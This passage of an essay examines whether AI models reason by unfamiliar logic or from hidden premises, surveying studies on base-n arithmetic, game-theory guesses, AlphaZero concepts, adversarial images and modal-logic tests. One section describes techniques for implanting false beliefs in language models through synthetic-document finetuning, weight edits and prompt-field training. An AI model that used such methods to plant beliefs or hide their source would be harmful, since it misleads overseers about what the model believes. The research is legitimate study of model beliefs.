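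Multiplication in base 7 was much harder. On average, the models left 40% of the problems unsolved, and the smallest model failed every problem with seven or more digits. It may have no procedure for multiplying in base 7, but occasional slips in carrying one out could also explain the failures. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes 49 single-digit products. A model that got each one right 90% of the time would get all 49 right only about once in 175 attempts, and it would still have to add them up. Liu and colleagues also point out that failing 32 times does not establish a permanent limit on what a model can do.

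Wrong answers are often the best evidence. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 had to add 411 and 421200 in base 5. The correct answer is 422111, but the model answered 422211. The base-10 answer would have been 421611, so the model had not simply ignored the instruction. In the column where it went wrong, 4 + 2 is 11 in base 5, so it should have written 1 and carried 1. It carried correctly but wrote 2, which looks like a slip. If a tester collected a few hundred wrong answers and most of them were correct in base 10, the better explanation would be that the model had not suspended its premise that numbers are in base 10.

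None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. A model that can write long proofs in Lean constantly works from stipulated definitions, so it probably has little trouble with two-digit sums in base 9. Testing it would require less familiar premises.

### Training a model to believe something false

Another weakness of a premise in a prompt is that the model may treat it as a supposition. People can work out what would follow if cakes baked at 450°F without believing it, and they will still bake a real cake at 350°F. By contrast, a model presumably takes its hidden premises to be true. Researchers can imitate a hidden premise with an implanted belief, which is a claim the model has been trained to treat as true.

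Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to change a model's premises, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. Another was to edit the model's weights directly to change a stored association, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F. The most laborious was synthetic document finetuning. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the new premise is true, then had a language model produce tens of thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained the model on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

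They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- To see whether the model used the claim in distant inferences, they gave it tasks that never mentioned the claim. A model that believes in the 450°F cake might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the estimate should be higher.
- To see whether the belief resisted challenge, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
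- To compare internal representations, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, to see whether the implanted claim looked like the true statements that the model already knew.

Direct editing did badly on all three tests. A convincing prompt got the model to use the claim, even in distant inferences, but the model often abandoned it when challenged, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for genuine knowledge. Training on synthetic documents often passed all three tests, but it worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One such claim was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by eight instead of four. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems, and the belief affected its estimates of how likely astronomers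 are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

These results matter here because the researchers know which premise they implanted. If a model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F gives an unusually high figure for oven repairs, ordinary reasoning from that premise explains the answer. An observer who didn't know about the training might suspect that the model follows unusual rules of inference.

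This argument has a gap, though. The description of the invented world includes some of the claim's implications, and the documents may spell out others, so a model could have read that bakeries replace their ovens often and repeated it without inferring anything. A test of inference needs a consequence that appears in none of the documents. The researchers have the full set, so they could search it to check that the consequence is absent.

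The gravity case also shows that a model can use a premise in one task and not in another. The model relied on the inverse-cube law in its physics answers but not when it criticised the text. So a tester who finds a premise behind one strange conclusion can't assume that the model used it to reach the next.

To apply the method to the valve, we could train a copy of the model on documents in which technicians routinely open that kind of valve by hand. If the original model assumed that the valve opens only when the alarm sounds, the copy should stop inferring the alarm from the open valve. If the copy kept making that inference, we would first have to check that it really believed the documents, because a shallow belief might not affect its reasoning. This check serves the same purpose as asking a model what comes after 38 to test whether it understands base 9, but measuring the depth of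 a belief is much more demanding.

### Beliefs that a tester can switch on and off

Training a new copy for every premise takes a lot of compute. It also changes the model's weights, so the copy may differ from the original in more than the premise. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to solve both problems by training one model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked field of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on synthetic documents about many false claims, and put each claim in the marked field before the documents about it. They then tested the model with claims it had never seen, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and stands in the Himalayas. One test question was how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

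Their measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim and never mentions that the prompt supplied it. On simple questions about unseen claims, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the trend was similar but the rates were lower. The beliefs were also shallower than those from training on a single claim. The model gave them up more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, especially if the claims contradicted basic knowledge.

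The original model did better than its score of 0.09 suggests. In a separate comparison on 80 claims, 30% of its answers acted on the claim, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. A model that writes "according to the facts provided" and then reasons correctly from the claim that a capital is in the Himalayas passes a test of inference rules. The stricter measure, which excludes answers that cite the prompt, matters when the model must treat the claim as its own knowledge, as it would a hidden premise.

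Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the claim without naming the prompt as its source in either its answer or its chain of thought. This raised the belief rate further, and on some tests the model came close to one trained on the particular claim. They warn that this also makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the reward is nearly the same as the measure. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. They therefore also looked at its activations, where words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared no more than they did for true claims. That is reassuring, but it is safest to keep at least one test of belief out of training.

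If the method holds up in larger models, it would suit counterfactual tests very well. A tester could put a claim in the field, ask a question, replace the claim with its opposite and ask again, without changing the weights. The claim may have less effect on larger models, since they contain more knowledge and have more capacity to detect when a claim conflicts with it.

### The beauty contest game

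Sometimes the premise is about other people. In a number-guessing game called a beauty contest, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so 33 would be a good choice. But if the others also see this, they will pick 33, and 22 is better. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own number.

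People rarely go that far. In a well-known 1995 experiment, students playing the two-thirds version picked 36.73 on average. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five language models played the same game, and their average picks ranged from 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini. Dolan's news report *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (2026) presented the findings as evidence of a different kind of logic.

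A different premise would explain the low numbers just as well. If a player assumes that everyone else is fully rational and expects all the other players to be rational too, ordinary reasoning leads to 0. That assumption would have been false of the students. Two-thirds of their average is about 24.5, so Llama's 2.80 would have been a poor guess and GPT-4o mini's 22.24 a good one. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov et al., 2012) argues that people's guesses also reflect their beliefs about the other players, as well as the number of steps they can reason through.

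The counterfactual test is to describe the opponents differently. If low guesses come from a premise about the opponents, they should rise when the opponents are described as less sophisticated, but if guessing low is a fixed habit, the guesses should stay the same. Alekseenko and colleagues tried several descriptions and collected 50 answers from each model for every description. The table gives average guesses for the two-thirds version. The test scores are from the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers.

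| Model | 24 players, low test scores | 24 players, high test scores | 2 players, first-year students | 2 players, conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.9 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.4 | 8.6 | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.9 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 0.5 | 18.7 | 0.9 |

Against high scorers, Gemini and Llama picked numbers close to 0, but against low scorers they picked about 24, much as a thoughtful person might. The pattern mostly held when the researchers reworded the prompt or presented the game as a television show, although GPT-4o mini was less consistent. So these models pick low numbers when the description of the game makes low numbers sensible, rather than following a rule of always playing the equilibrium.

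However, the prompt changed the model's supposed ability along with its opponents', because it told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as they did. A higher guess against low scorers might then be a prediction about them or an imitation of a weak player. One answer from GPT-4o mini suggests prediction. It reasoned that students without training in game theory might pick about 50, which would make 33 the target, then allowed for some of them thinking further ahead and arrived at 22. A cleaner experiment would tell the model that it is an expert playing against novices, then that it is a novice playing against experts. If it guessed higher against the novices, imitation would no longer explain the results.

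The two-player games in the table are a different kind of test, because there the premise about the opponent shouldn't matter. The average of two numbers is halfway between them, and two-thirds of that average is always nearer to the lower one. For example, if the players pick 20 and 50, the average is 35 and the target is about 23, so 20 wins. Because the lower number always wins, 0 can never lose, though it can tie with another 0, and economists call it a weakly dominant strategy. A player who sees this can pick 0 without knowing anything about the opponent.

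All five models nevertheless guessed higher against a student than against someone from the audience of a conference on decision-making. This is better read as a sign that the models missed that 0 is the best choice in the two-player game, whatever the opponent does. Their explanations also suggest this, since none of them mentioned it. Alekseenko and colleagues instead count the higher guesses among the signs that the models adapt as they should. GPT-4o mini's reasoning about students who pick 50 came from this version of the game. It treated the average as decided by the other players, which is nearly true with 24 players but badly wrong with two.

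But people make this mistake too. In the original two-player experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of the conference audience picked 0. The students averaged 35.57 and the conference audience 21.73, a difference in the same direction as the one between the models' guesses. If people and models both carry over a habit that works in large groups to a case where it fails, that would explain the mistake without any difference in their rules of inference.

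A later paper, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of telling a model how clever it is. In the study, GPT-5 and human volunteers played a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents of three levels of sophistication. The moves were given arbitrary letters as names for the models, because language models have biases in the ordinary game. Each opponent played 40 rounds, and players could infer its strategy only from its moves. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and did so better than the people. Here the model drew its premise about the opponent from evidence, and its choices changed with that premise.

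## Giving people what the model knows and seeing whether they agree

A tester can give people the premises they lack instead of changing the model's premises. Suppose engineers reject the model's conclusion that the alarm is sounding, but accept it after seeing a wiring diagram in which only the alarm circuit drives the valve. They got there by their ordinary rules of inference, so a difference in premises is enough to explain the earlier disagreement. Luria's question about cotton worked similarly, since some villagers accepted the conclusion once he asked them to go by his words alone.

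If people agreed with the model once they knew what it knows, their earlier disagreement would no longer be evidence that it had used a bad rule of inference. The model may still have used a bad rule that happened to give the same answer.

A wiring diagram is easy to hand over. The test is much harder when nobody can put what the model knows into words.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

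AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing itself, without human games. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

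The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They looked for a direction, using as few components as possible, along which the preferred line scores higher than the inferior lines at every step. Such a direction measures something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the comparison finds things the plan avoids. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

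Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then tested whether the remaining concepts were new by trying to reconstruct each one from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand.

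Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, first solved puzzles on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The first grandmaster went from 0 of 12 correct to 5 of 12, the second from 4 to 7 of 12, the third from 3 to 5 of 12, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

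In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's new position matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, by the usual count nine points for six. White is better after that trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. So a player who knew how much that pawn mattered could choose AlphaZero's move for ordinary reasons. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

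### How much the grandmasters' scores prove

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which is fair for a study of four people. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of eleven puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. That puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, instead of about seven.

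A more serious problem is that the paper describes no group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for such moves anyway. They had a control that could separate learning a particular concept from general improvement when they taught a neural network, but not when they taught the grandmasters.

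*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment in Go by Shin and colleagues. Players with access to an open program like AlphaZero improved significantly, while their peers in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. This makes it more likely that strong players learn from such programs, but they may learn moves without learning the reasons for them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since one became public in 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions.

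It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues distinguish new knowledge from new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, but they deliberately count both as "superhuman knowledge", and worked examples could teach either. A player might learn that a pawn on h6 is a weakness in a certain kind of position, which is a premise, or learn to worry less about material in every position, which is closer to an inferential principle. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero has different priors from human players about which concepts matter in a position. Its judgment could therefore be very different, but this gives no reason to suspect a different logic, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters play by the same rules of chess and can follow the same variations.

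### Training a classifier on pictures with the wrong labels

Sometimes people cannot see the content. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people notice no change, but a classifier mislabels it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) mentions an image of an elephant that a network confidently labels as a clock. It looks as if the network draws conclusions in a very strange way, or is broken.

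Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that classifiers pick up real patterns that people miss. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

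where E is the average over images and their labels. In other words, the feature is correlated with the right answer. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst small change to each image. The shape of an animal's ears is probably robust, whereas a faint texture might be useful until someone alters a few pixel values.

To find out whether classifiers use features of the second kind, the researchers built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

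1. They trained a classifier on ordinary pictures with correct labels.
2. They took each training picture, say of a dog, and chose a different target class, say "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly until the classifier labelled the picture "cat". To a person, it still showed a dog.
4. They saved the altered picture with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
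6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible animal gives almost no clue to the label. With fixed targets, dogs might always be labeled as cats, so the visible animal points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned from ears and tails would then call most ordinary dogs cats. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary pictures for two standard collections of images.

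| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The new classifiers did far better, although a person looking through their training pictures would have found nearly every label wrong. Learning the alterations would not have helped with ordinary pictures if they had been meaningless noise, so they must have contained something that ordinary pictures of the target class also contain. Ilyas and colleagues concede that traces of visible features could leak into the alterations and explain a little of the accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets, the visible features count against the right answer, so the 43.7% accuracy is harder to explain by leakage.

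The classifier's mistake about the altered dog can therefore come from ordinary induction. Pictures with a certain pattern have nearly always been of cats, and this one has the pattern, so it is probably of a cat. Someone who could measure the pattern but not see the dog might well reach the same conclusion.

This experiment resembles the teaching test, except that it trained another neural network instead of teaching a person. It shows that the patterns can carry over between classifiers, which may share a tendency to detect them, but not that people would find the patterns useful.

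### Whether the patterns are real, artefacts or bugs

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for example, appears reliably in photographs taken towards a bright light, so it carries information, but anyone who took it for an object in the scene would be wrong. A classifier that relies on an artefact has a premise that is predictive but easy to misread. Buckner recommends finding out how such patterns arise before trusting or discarding them. One way to start is to train systems by several unrelated methods and see whether the same pattern appears.

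Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They took robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained on labelled images, then tried to learn from them by four methods, three of which do not use labels at that stage. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that the same method got from whole images, and the non-robust ones only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. We would expect this of artefacts, though a real pattern might also be useful only to some learners. The result also blurs the line between content and inductive bias, because how useful the content is depends on how the learner generalises from its data.

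Some adversarial examples work on only one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the relabelling result, then checked whether alterations that fooled one network also affected four others trained in the same way from different random starting points. With the smallest alterations, up to 64.3% of the successful examples had little effect on the other networks, so the researchers class them as bugs in one network. With alterations eight times as large, the figure was 0.2%. A tester who sees a strange classification should therefore try the same input on other networks trained in the same way before looking for hidden knowledge. Even if the networks agree, that doesn't prove the pattern is real, because they could share an artefact of their training.

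Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A small change in one feature can then interfere with another. If so, the network might respond as if a cat feature were present when it isn't, which is more like a slip than a hidden premise.

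The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built a small network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. After training against adversarial changes, the network dropped exactly the 70 faint features, so it had fewer features to pack together. But Elimadi had made those features non-robust by making them faint, so this is only modest evidence about real images.

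People may be somewhat sensitive to the patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle adversarial changes influence human perception. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people saw pictures that an algorithm had evolved until a classifier labelled them as things like bagels and pinwheels. People could often tell which of two labels the classifier had chosen. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this means, because agreement fell to near chance when its experiments controlled for superficial clues such as colour and for the choice of labels. Even when people can predict the classifier's label, they may not think it describes the picture.

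### What agreement and disagreement leave open

Any attempt to teach people what a model knows faces the same gap between predicting the model's answers and agreeing with them. Someone may repeat the model's answer because the model has usually been right. That can be sensible, but the person is then reasoning from a premise about the model's reliability and may have learned nothing about valves. The chess study partly avoided this because the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. But it counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so a player who had learned to imitate the program's style would also have scored well.

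Failure to teach is even harder to interpret. The two concepts on which scores fell might have needed more examples, more time or a better explanation. Other content may be too complex to hold in mind, just as people can check an AI proof in Lean but struggle to follow it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. If the deeper layers use concepts that people have no words for, a lesson in familiar terms could leave out what matters, even if the network follows the same rules of inference as people.

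### A test that guards against deference

In the valve example, a tester could first record what each engineer thinks and how confident they are, then randomly assign them to four groups. The engineers shouldn't know which group they are in.

| What the group receives | What a change towards the model's answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing except a second attempt | Further thought or practice |
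| Only the model's conclusion | Deference |
| An equally detailed but irrelevant diagram | A general effect of seeing technical material |
| The relevant wiring diagram, with no mention of the model | Use of the missing content, if the change is larger than in the other groups |

Half of the second group should receive the opposite of the model's real conclusion. If they accept it as readily as the other half accepts the real one, their agreement depends little on the facts about valves.

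The engineers should then answer questions about new cases. Suppose the diagram also shows a second valve with a manual override. Engineers who use the diagram won't infer an alarm when that valve is open, but those who have only learned to associate open valves with alarms will. Finally, the tester can say that the diagram belongs to another plant. Anyone whose conclusion depended on the diagram should return to their earlier view.

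With only four grandmasters, separate groups would be too small, but each player could serve as their own control. One pair could study concepts A and B while the other studied C and D, and all four players could be tested on all four concepts before and after. Priming should raise a player's scores on every concept, while learning should mostly raise scores on the two that player studied. The final test could also include positions that look like AlphaZero's puzzles but differ in one detail, so that provoking the pawn to h6 no longer helps. A player who had understood the idea would put the bishop on e3 at once, whereas one who had copied the manoeuvre would still play it to g5 first.

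If engineers still reject the conclusion after the lesson, the tester should check whether they can restate each premise, believe it, and can apply it to a simple new case. An engineer who fails one of these checks needs a better lesson, or better evidence that the diagram is accurate. If engineers pass every check and still won't draw the conclusion, missing content becomes a much weaker explanation, though the reconstruction may still have left out a premise. If it hasn't, the engineers and the model differ in how they get from the premises to the conclusion.

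## Changing the logic while the premises stay fixed

The most direct way to test a model for a different rule of inference is to keep the premises and conclusion word for word the same and change the logic it is told to use. With a well-chosen problem, the correct verdict changes from "valid" to "invalid". A model that follows the stated logic will change its verdict too, while one that can reason in only one way will give the same verdict both times. In the base-9 sums, by contrast, a premise changed and the procedure stayed the same.

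Modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", is a good subject for the test because logicians have worked out several rival systems of it in detail.

### Worlds and what is accessible from them

Logicians usually explain "necessarily" and "possibly" with possible worlds. A world is a complete way things could be, and the worlds that count as possible from it are called accessible. "Necessarily P" is true at a world if P is true at every world accessible from it. "Possibly P" is true if P is true at one or more of them.

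Which inferences are valid depends on which worlds are accessible from which. Even the seemingly undeniable inference from "necessarily P" to "possibly P" is valid only if every world has some world accessible from it. At a world with no accessible worlds, "necessarily P" is trivially true, since there is no accessible world where P fails, but "possibly P" is false.

Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, built pairs of problems on this fact. In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding at the current world. The proposed conclusion is that from every accessible world, some world where both are true is accessible. The inference has the form "P, so necessarily possibly P". In both versions, every world is accessible from itself. One version adds that accessibility is symmetric, so if one world is accessible from another, the reverse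 also holds. The other adds that it is transitive, so any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one.

We can picture the worlds as states of a plant, and the accessible worlds as the states it could get into next. Symmetry means the plant can undo any change. Whatever state it moves to, it could go straight back to the present one, in which the alarm is sounding, so the inference is valid. Transitivity does not guarantee this. Suppose the alarm can burn out beyond repair. A plant with a working alarm can stay as it is or move to the burnt-out state, but a plant in the burnt-out state can only stay there. Accessibility here is transitive, and each state is accessible from itself, but no state with a sounding alarm is accessible from the burnt-out one, so the inference is invalid.

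Other inferences depend on transitivity, such as "necessarily P, so it is necessary that P is necessary". If P holds in every state that the plant can reach in one step, transitivity ensures that P also holds in every state it can reach in two. Symmetry doesn't ensure this. For example, if pressure can be low, medium or high and can change by only one level at a time, a plant at low pressure can reach high pressure in two steps but not in one.

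### The scores on 160 pairs

The main test has 160 such pairs. Half contrast symmetry with transitivity, and half contrast two conditions on which objects exist. For example, in the second half, suppose everything that exists now has verified status at every accessible world. It follows that everything at those worlds has verified status only if no new objects can appear there, because a new object could be unverified. The prompts stated the conditions without naming the logical systems and called for a "yes" or "no" answer. Theorem-proving programs supplied the correct answers, and a separate program checked a counterexample for every invalid inference.

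A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its answers are right. A model that applies one fixed logic regardless of the prompt gives the same answer twice and scores 0%. Random answers would score 25%. A model that ignores the formula and always answers "yes" for symmetry and "no" for transitivity would score 50%, because each condition makes the inference valid in half of the pairs. To score above 50%, a model has to use the condition and the formula together.

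| Model | Symmetry or transitivity | Objects disappearing or appearing | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, allowed to reason | 91.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

The first five rows are for models that had to answer immediately. The two DeepSeek models did far worse than random guessing, because they usually gave the same answer to both versions. Claude Sonnet 5's score understates its logical ability, because in more than a quarter of the pairs at least one of its responses was not a usable "yes" or "no". It got 89.7% of the remaining pairs right.

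The last row is the most informative. When Andrieu and Sileo let DeepSeek V4 Flash reason before answering the same prompts, its score rose from 4.4% to 88.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, from 18.2% to 63.7%, on a broader set of 400 pairs about accessibility.

### Habit, slip and competence

Extra time to reason doesn't teach a model modal logic, so Flash must already have had the competence that its immediate answers didn't show. That makes its errors slips by the definition used here. Slips should be irregular, but these followed a pattern. In the broader set, the models that answered immediately mostly erred by saying "yes". When the prompt said only that every world is accessible from itself, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted all the valid inferences and about 72% of the invalid ones. A tester who saw only quick answers could easily mistake such a regular error for a rule of inference.

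To test whether the models had a logic of their own, Andrieu and Sileo left the condition out of the 400 problems about accessibility. They asked each question in two opposite forms, so that a habit of saying "yes" would show up as inconsistency. The GPT and Claude models were consistent on at least 347 of the 400 problems, and the DeepSeek models on only about half. The consistent answers best fitted familiar logics. For some models this was K, which puts no condition on accessibility, and for others it was T, in which every world is accessible from itself and whatever is necessary is therefore true.

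If these default logics had caused the errors, a model that leans towards T should have wrongly answered "yes" more often in cases where the answer under T is "yes". Andrieu and Sileo could check this in three models. One showed almost no difference, and the other two wrongly answered "yes" less often in those cases, by 11 and 28 percentage points. So the models have default logics, but a general tendency to answer "yes" explains their mistakes better.

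Terra's score also depended heavily on how the condition was worded. On 50 pairs, it scored 38% when the prompt used words like "symmetric", 6% when the prompt spelled out what those words mean, and 44% when the whole problem was in formal notation. Someone who understood symmetry as a general condition should do about as well with the definition as with the name. Terra's quick answers seem to come from a mix of responses to particular wordings rather than from a general understanding of the condition.

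Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help enough. Andrieu and Sileo asked GPT-4.1, an older model, to explain its answers in up to five sentences, and it got 30% of the 50 pairs right. In one problem, where accessibility was not transitive, it inferred that a claim true at every world accessible from the current one must also be true at every world accessible from those. Its reason was that each world is accessible from itself, but this establishes the claim only at the first group of worlds. One could describe the mistake as an invalid inference or as an unstated premise that accessibility is transitive.

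A model could get a perfect score without adopting a new logic, because "accessibility is symmetric" is a premise about worlds, and anyone can work out its consequences by ordinary reasoning. Andrieu and Sileo used the theorem provers in this way, translating each modal problem into classical logic before running them. Flash also uses ordinary reasoning in a published example, where its argument is that with no accessible worlds the premise would be trivially true and the conclusion might still be false. A good score therefore rules out the use of one fixed modal logic, but the model may be using the same basic rules of inference throughout, as people who study modal logics do.

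### Stating what "not" means

In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on negation. In rule-based computer programs, "not P" commonly means that P can't be established, and logicians disagree about what to conclude when such rules are circular. Suppose pump A runs if pump B is not running, and pump B runs if pump A is not running. There are two consistent outcomes: only A runs, or only B runs. Under the credulous reading, the answer to "Is A running?" is yes, because A runs in at least one consistent outcome. Under the sceptical reading, the answer is no, because A doesn't run in all of them. Under the well-founded reading, the answer is undefined.

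When the prompt specified which reading to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every problem correctly. Three older open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. These three also changed their answers in more than half of cases when the researchers listed the same rules in a different order.

When the prompt specified no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 problems. They gave a definite answer only if there was at least one consistent outcome and all consistent outcomes gave the same answer. Otherwise they said that it could not be determined. This is a sensible way to treat an ambiguous question, and both models abandoned it as soon as the prompt specified something else. But it matches none of the four readings in the test, so someone relying on a logic programming textbook might take it for an alien logic. Until someone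 has asked a model to reason differently, an unfamiliar default is only weak evidence that it follows different rules of inference.

### Inferences that models accept without instructions

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model which logic to apply. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models which conclusions they could infer from short premises. Each pattern, including affirming the consequent, came with 20 ordinary examples and 20 with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". Acceptance rates for the two versions had a correlation of 0.85, so the models were mostly responding to the form of the argument. When they had to answer immediately, the best model got 89.5% right on patterns that logicians agree about.

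Some of the errors fit no consistent logic. Given the premise "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been there", several models concluded that Mary was absent when told that it was not the case that Sue must have been there, but not when told that Sue might not have been there. Yet the same models accepted that these two statements about Sue are equivalent. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models had overgeneralized modus tollens. Only the version with "not the case" looks like an instance of it.

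Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with obligations. "It is obligatory, so it is permitted" and "It is not permitted, so it is not obligatory" are two forms of the same principle, but models often accepted one and not the other. A model with a coherent deviant logic could reject both, but accepting only one suggests that it has learned some sentence patterns better than others.

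### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because the second alternative could be true even if Sally has a king. But 60% of people said it does, according to *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025).

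Their explanation comes from the erotetic theory of reasoning, in which people treat a premise like the first one as a question with several possible answers. Sally's king matches part of one answer, so people settle on that answer and discard the other too soon. The researchers used a computer implementation of the theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into a particular fallacy. They gave these to 38 models from early 2025 or before and asked what, if anything, followed.

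The models answered correctly 40.6% of the time on average, and models that ranked higher in general ability were no more accurate. But a larger share of the higher-ranked models' errors were ones that the theory predicts people will make (ρ = 0.36). Richardson and colleagues overstate this result when they say that stronger models are more likely to commit human-like fallacies, because they found no significant relationship between a model's strength and how often it committed these fallacies overall. The correlation is also modest, and they compared the models with the theory's predictions instead of with people's answers to the same 383 problems.

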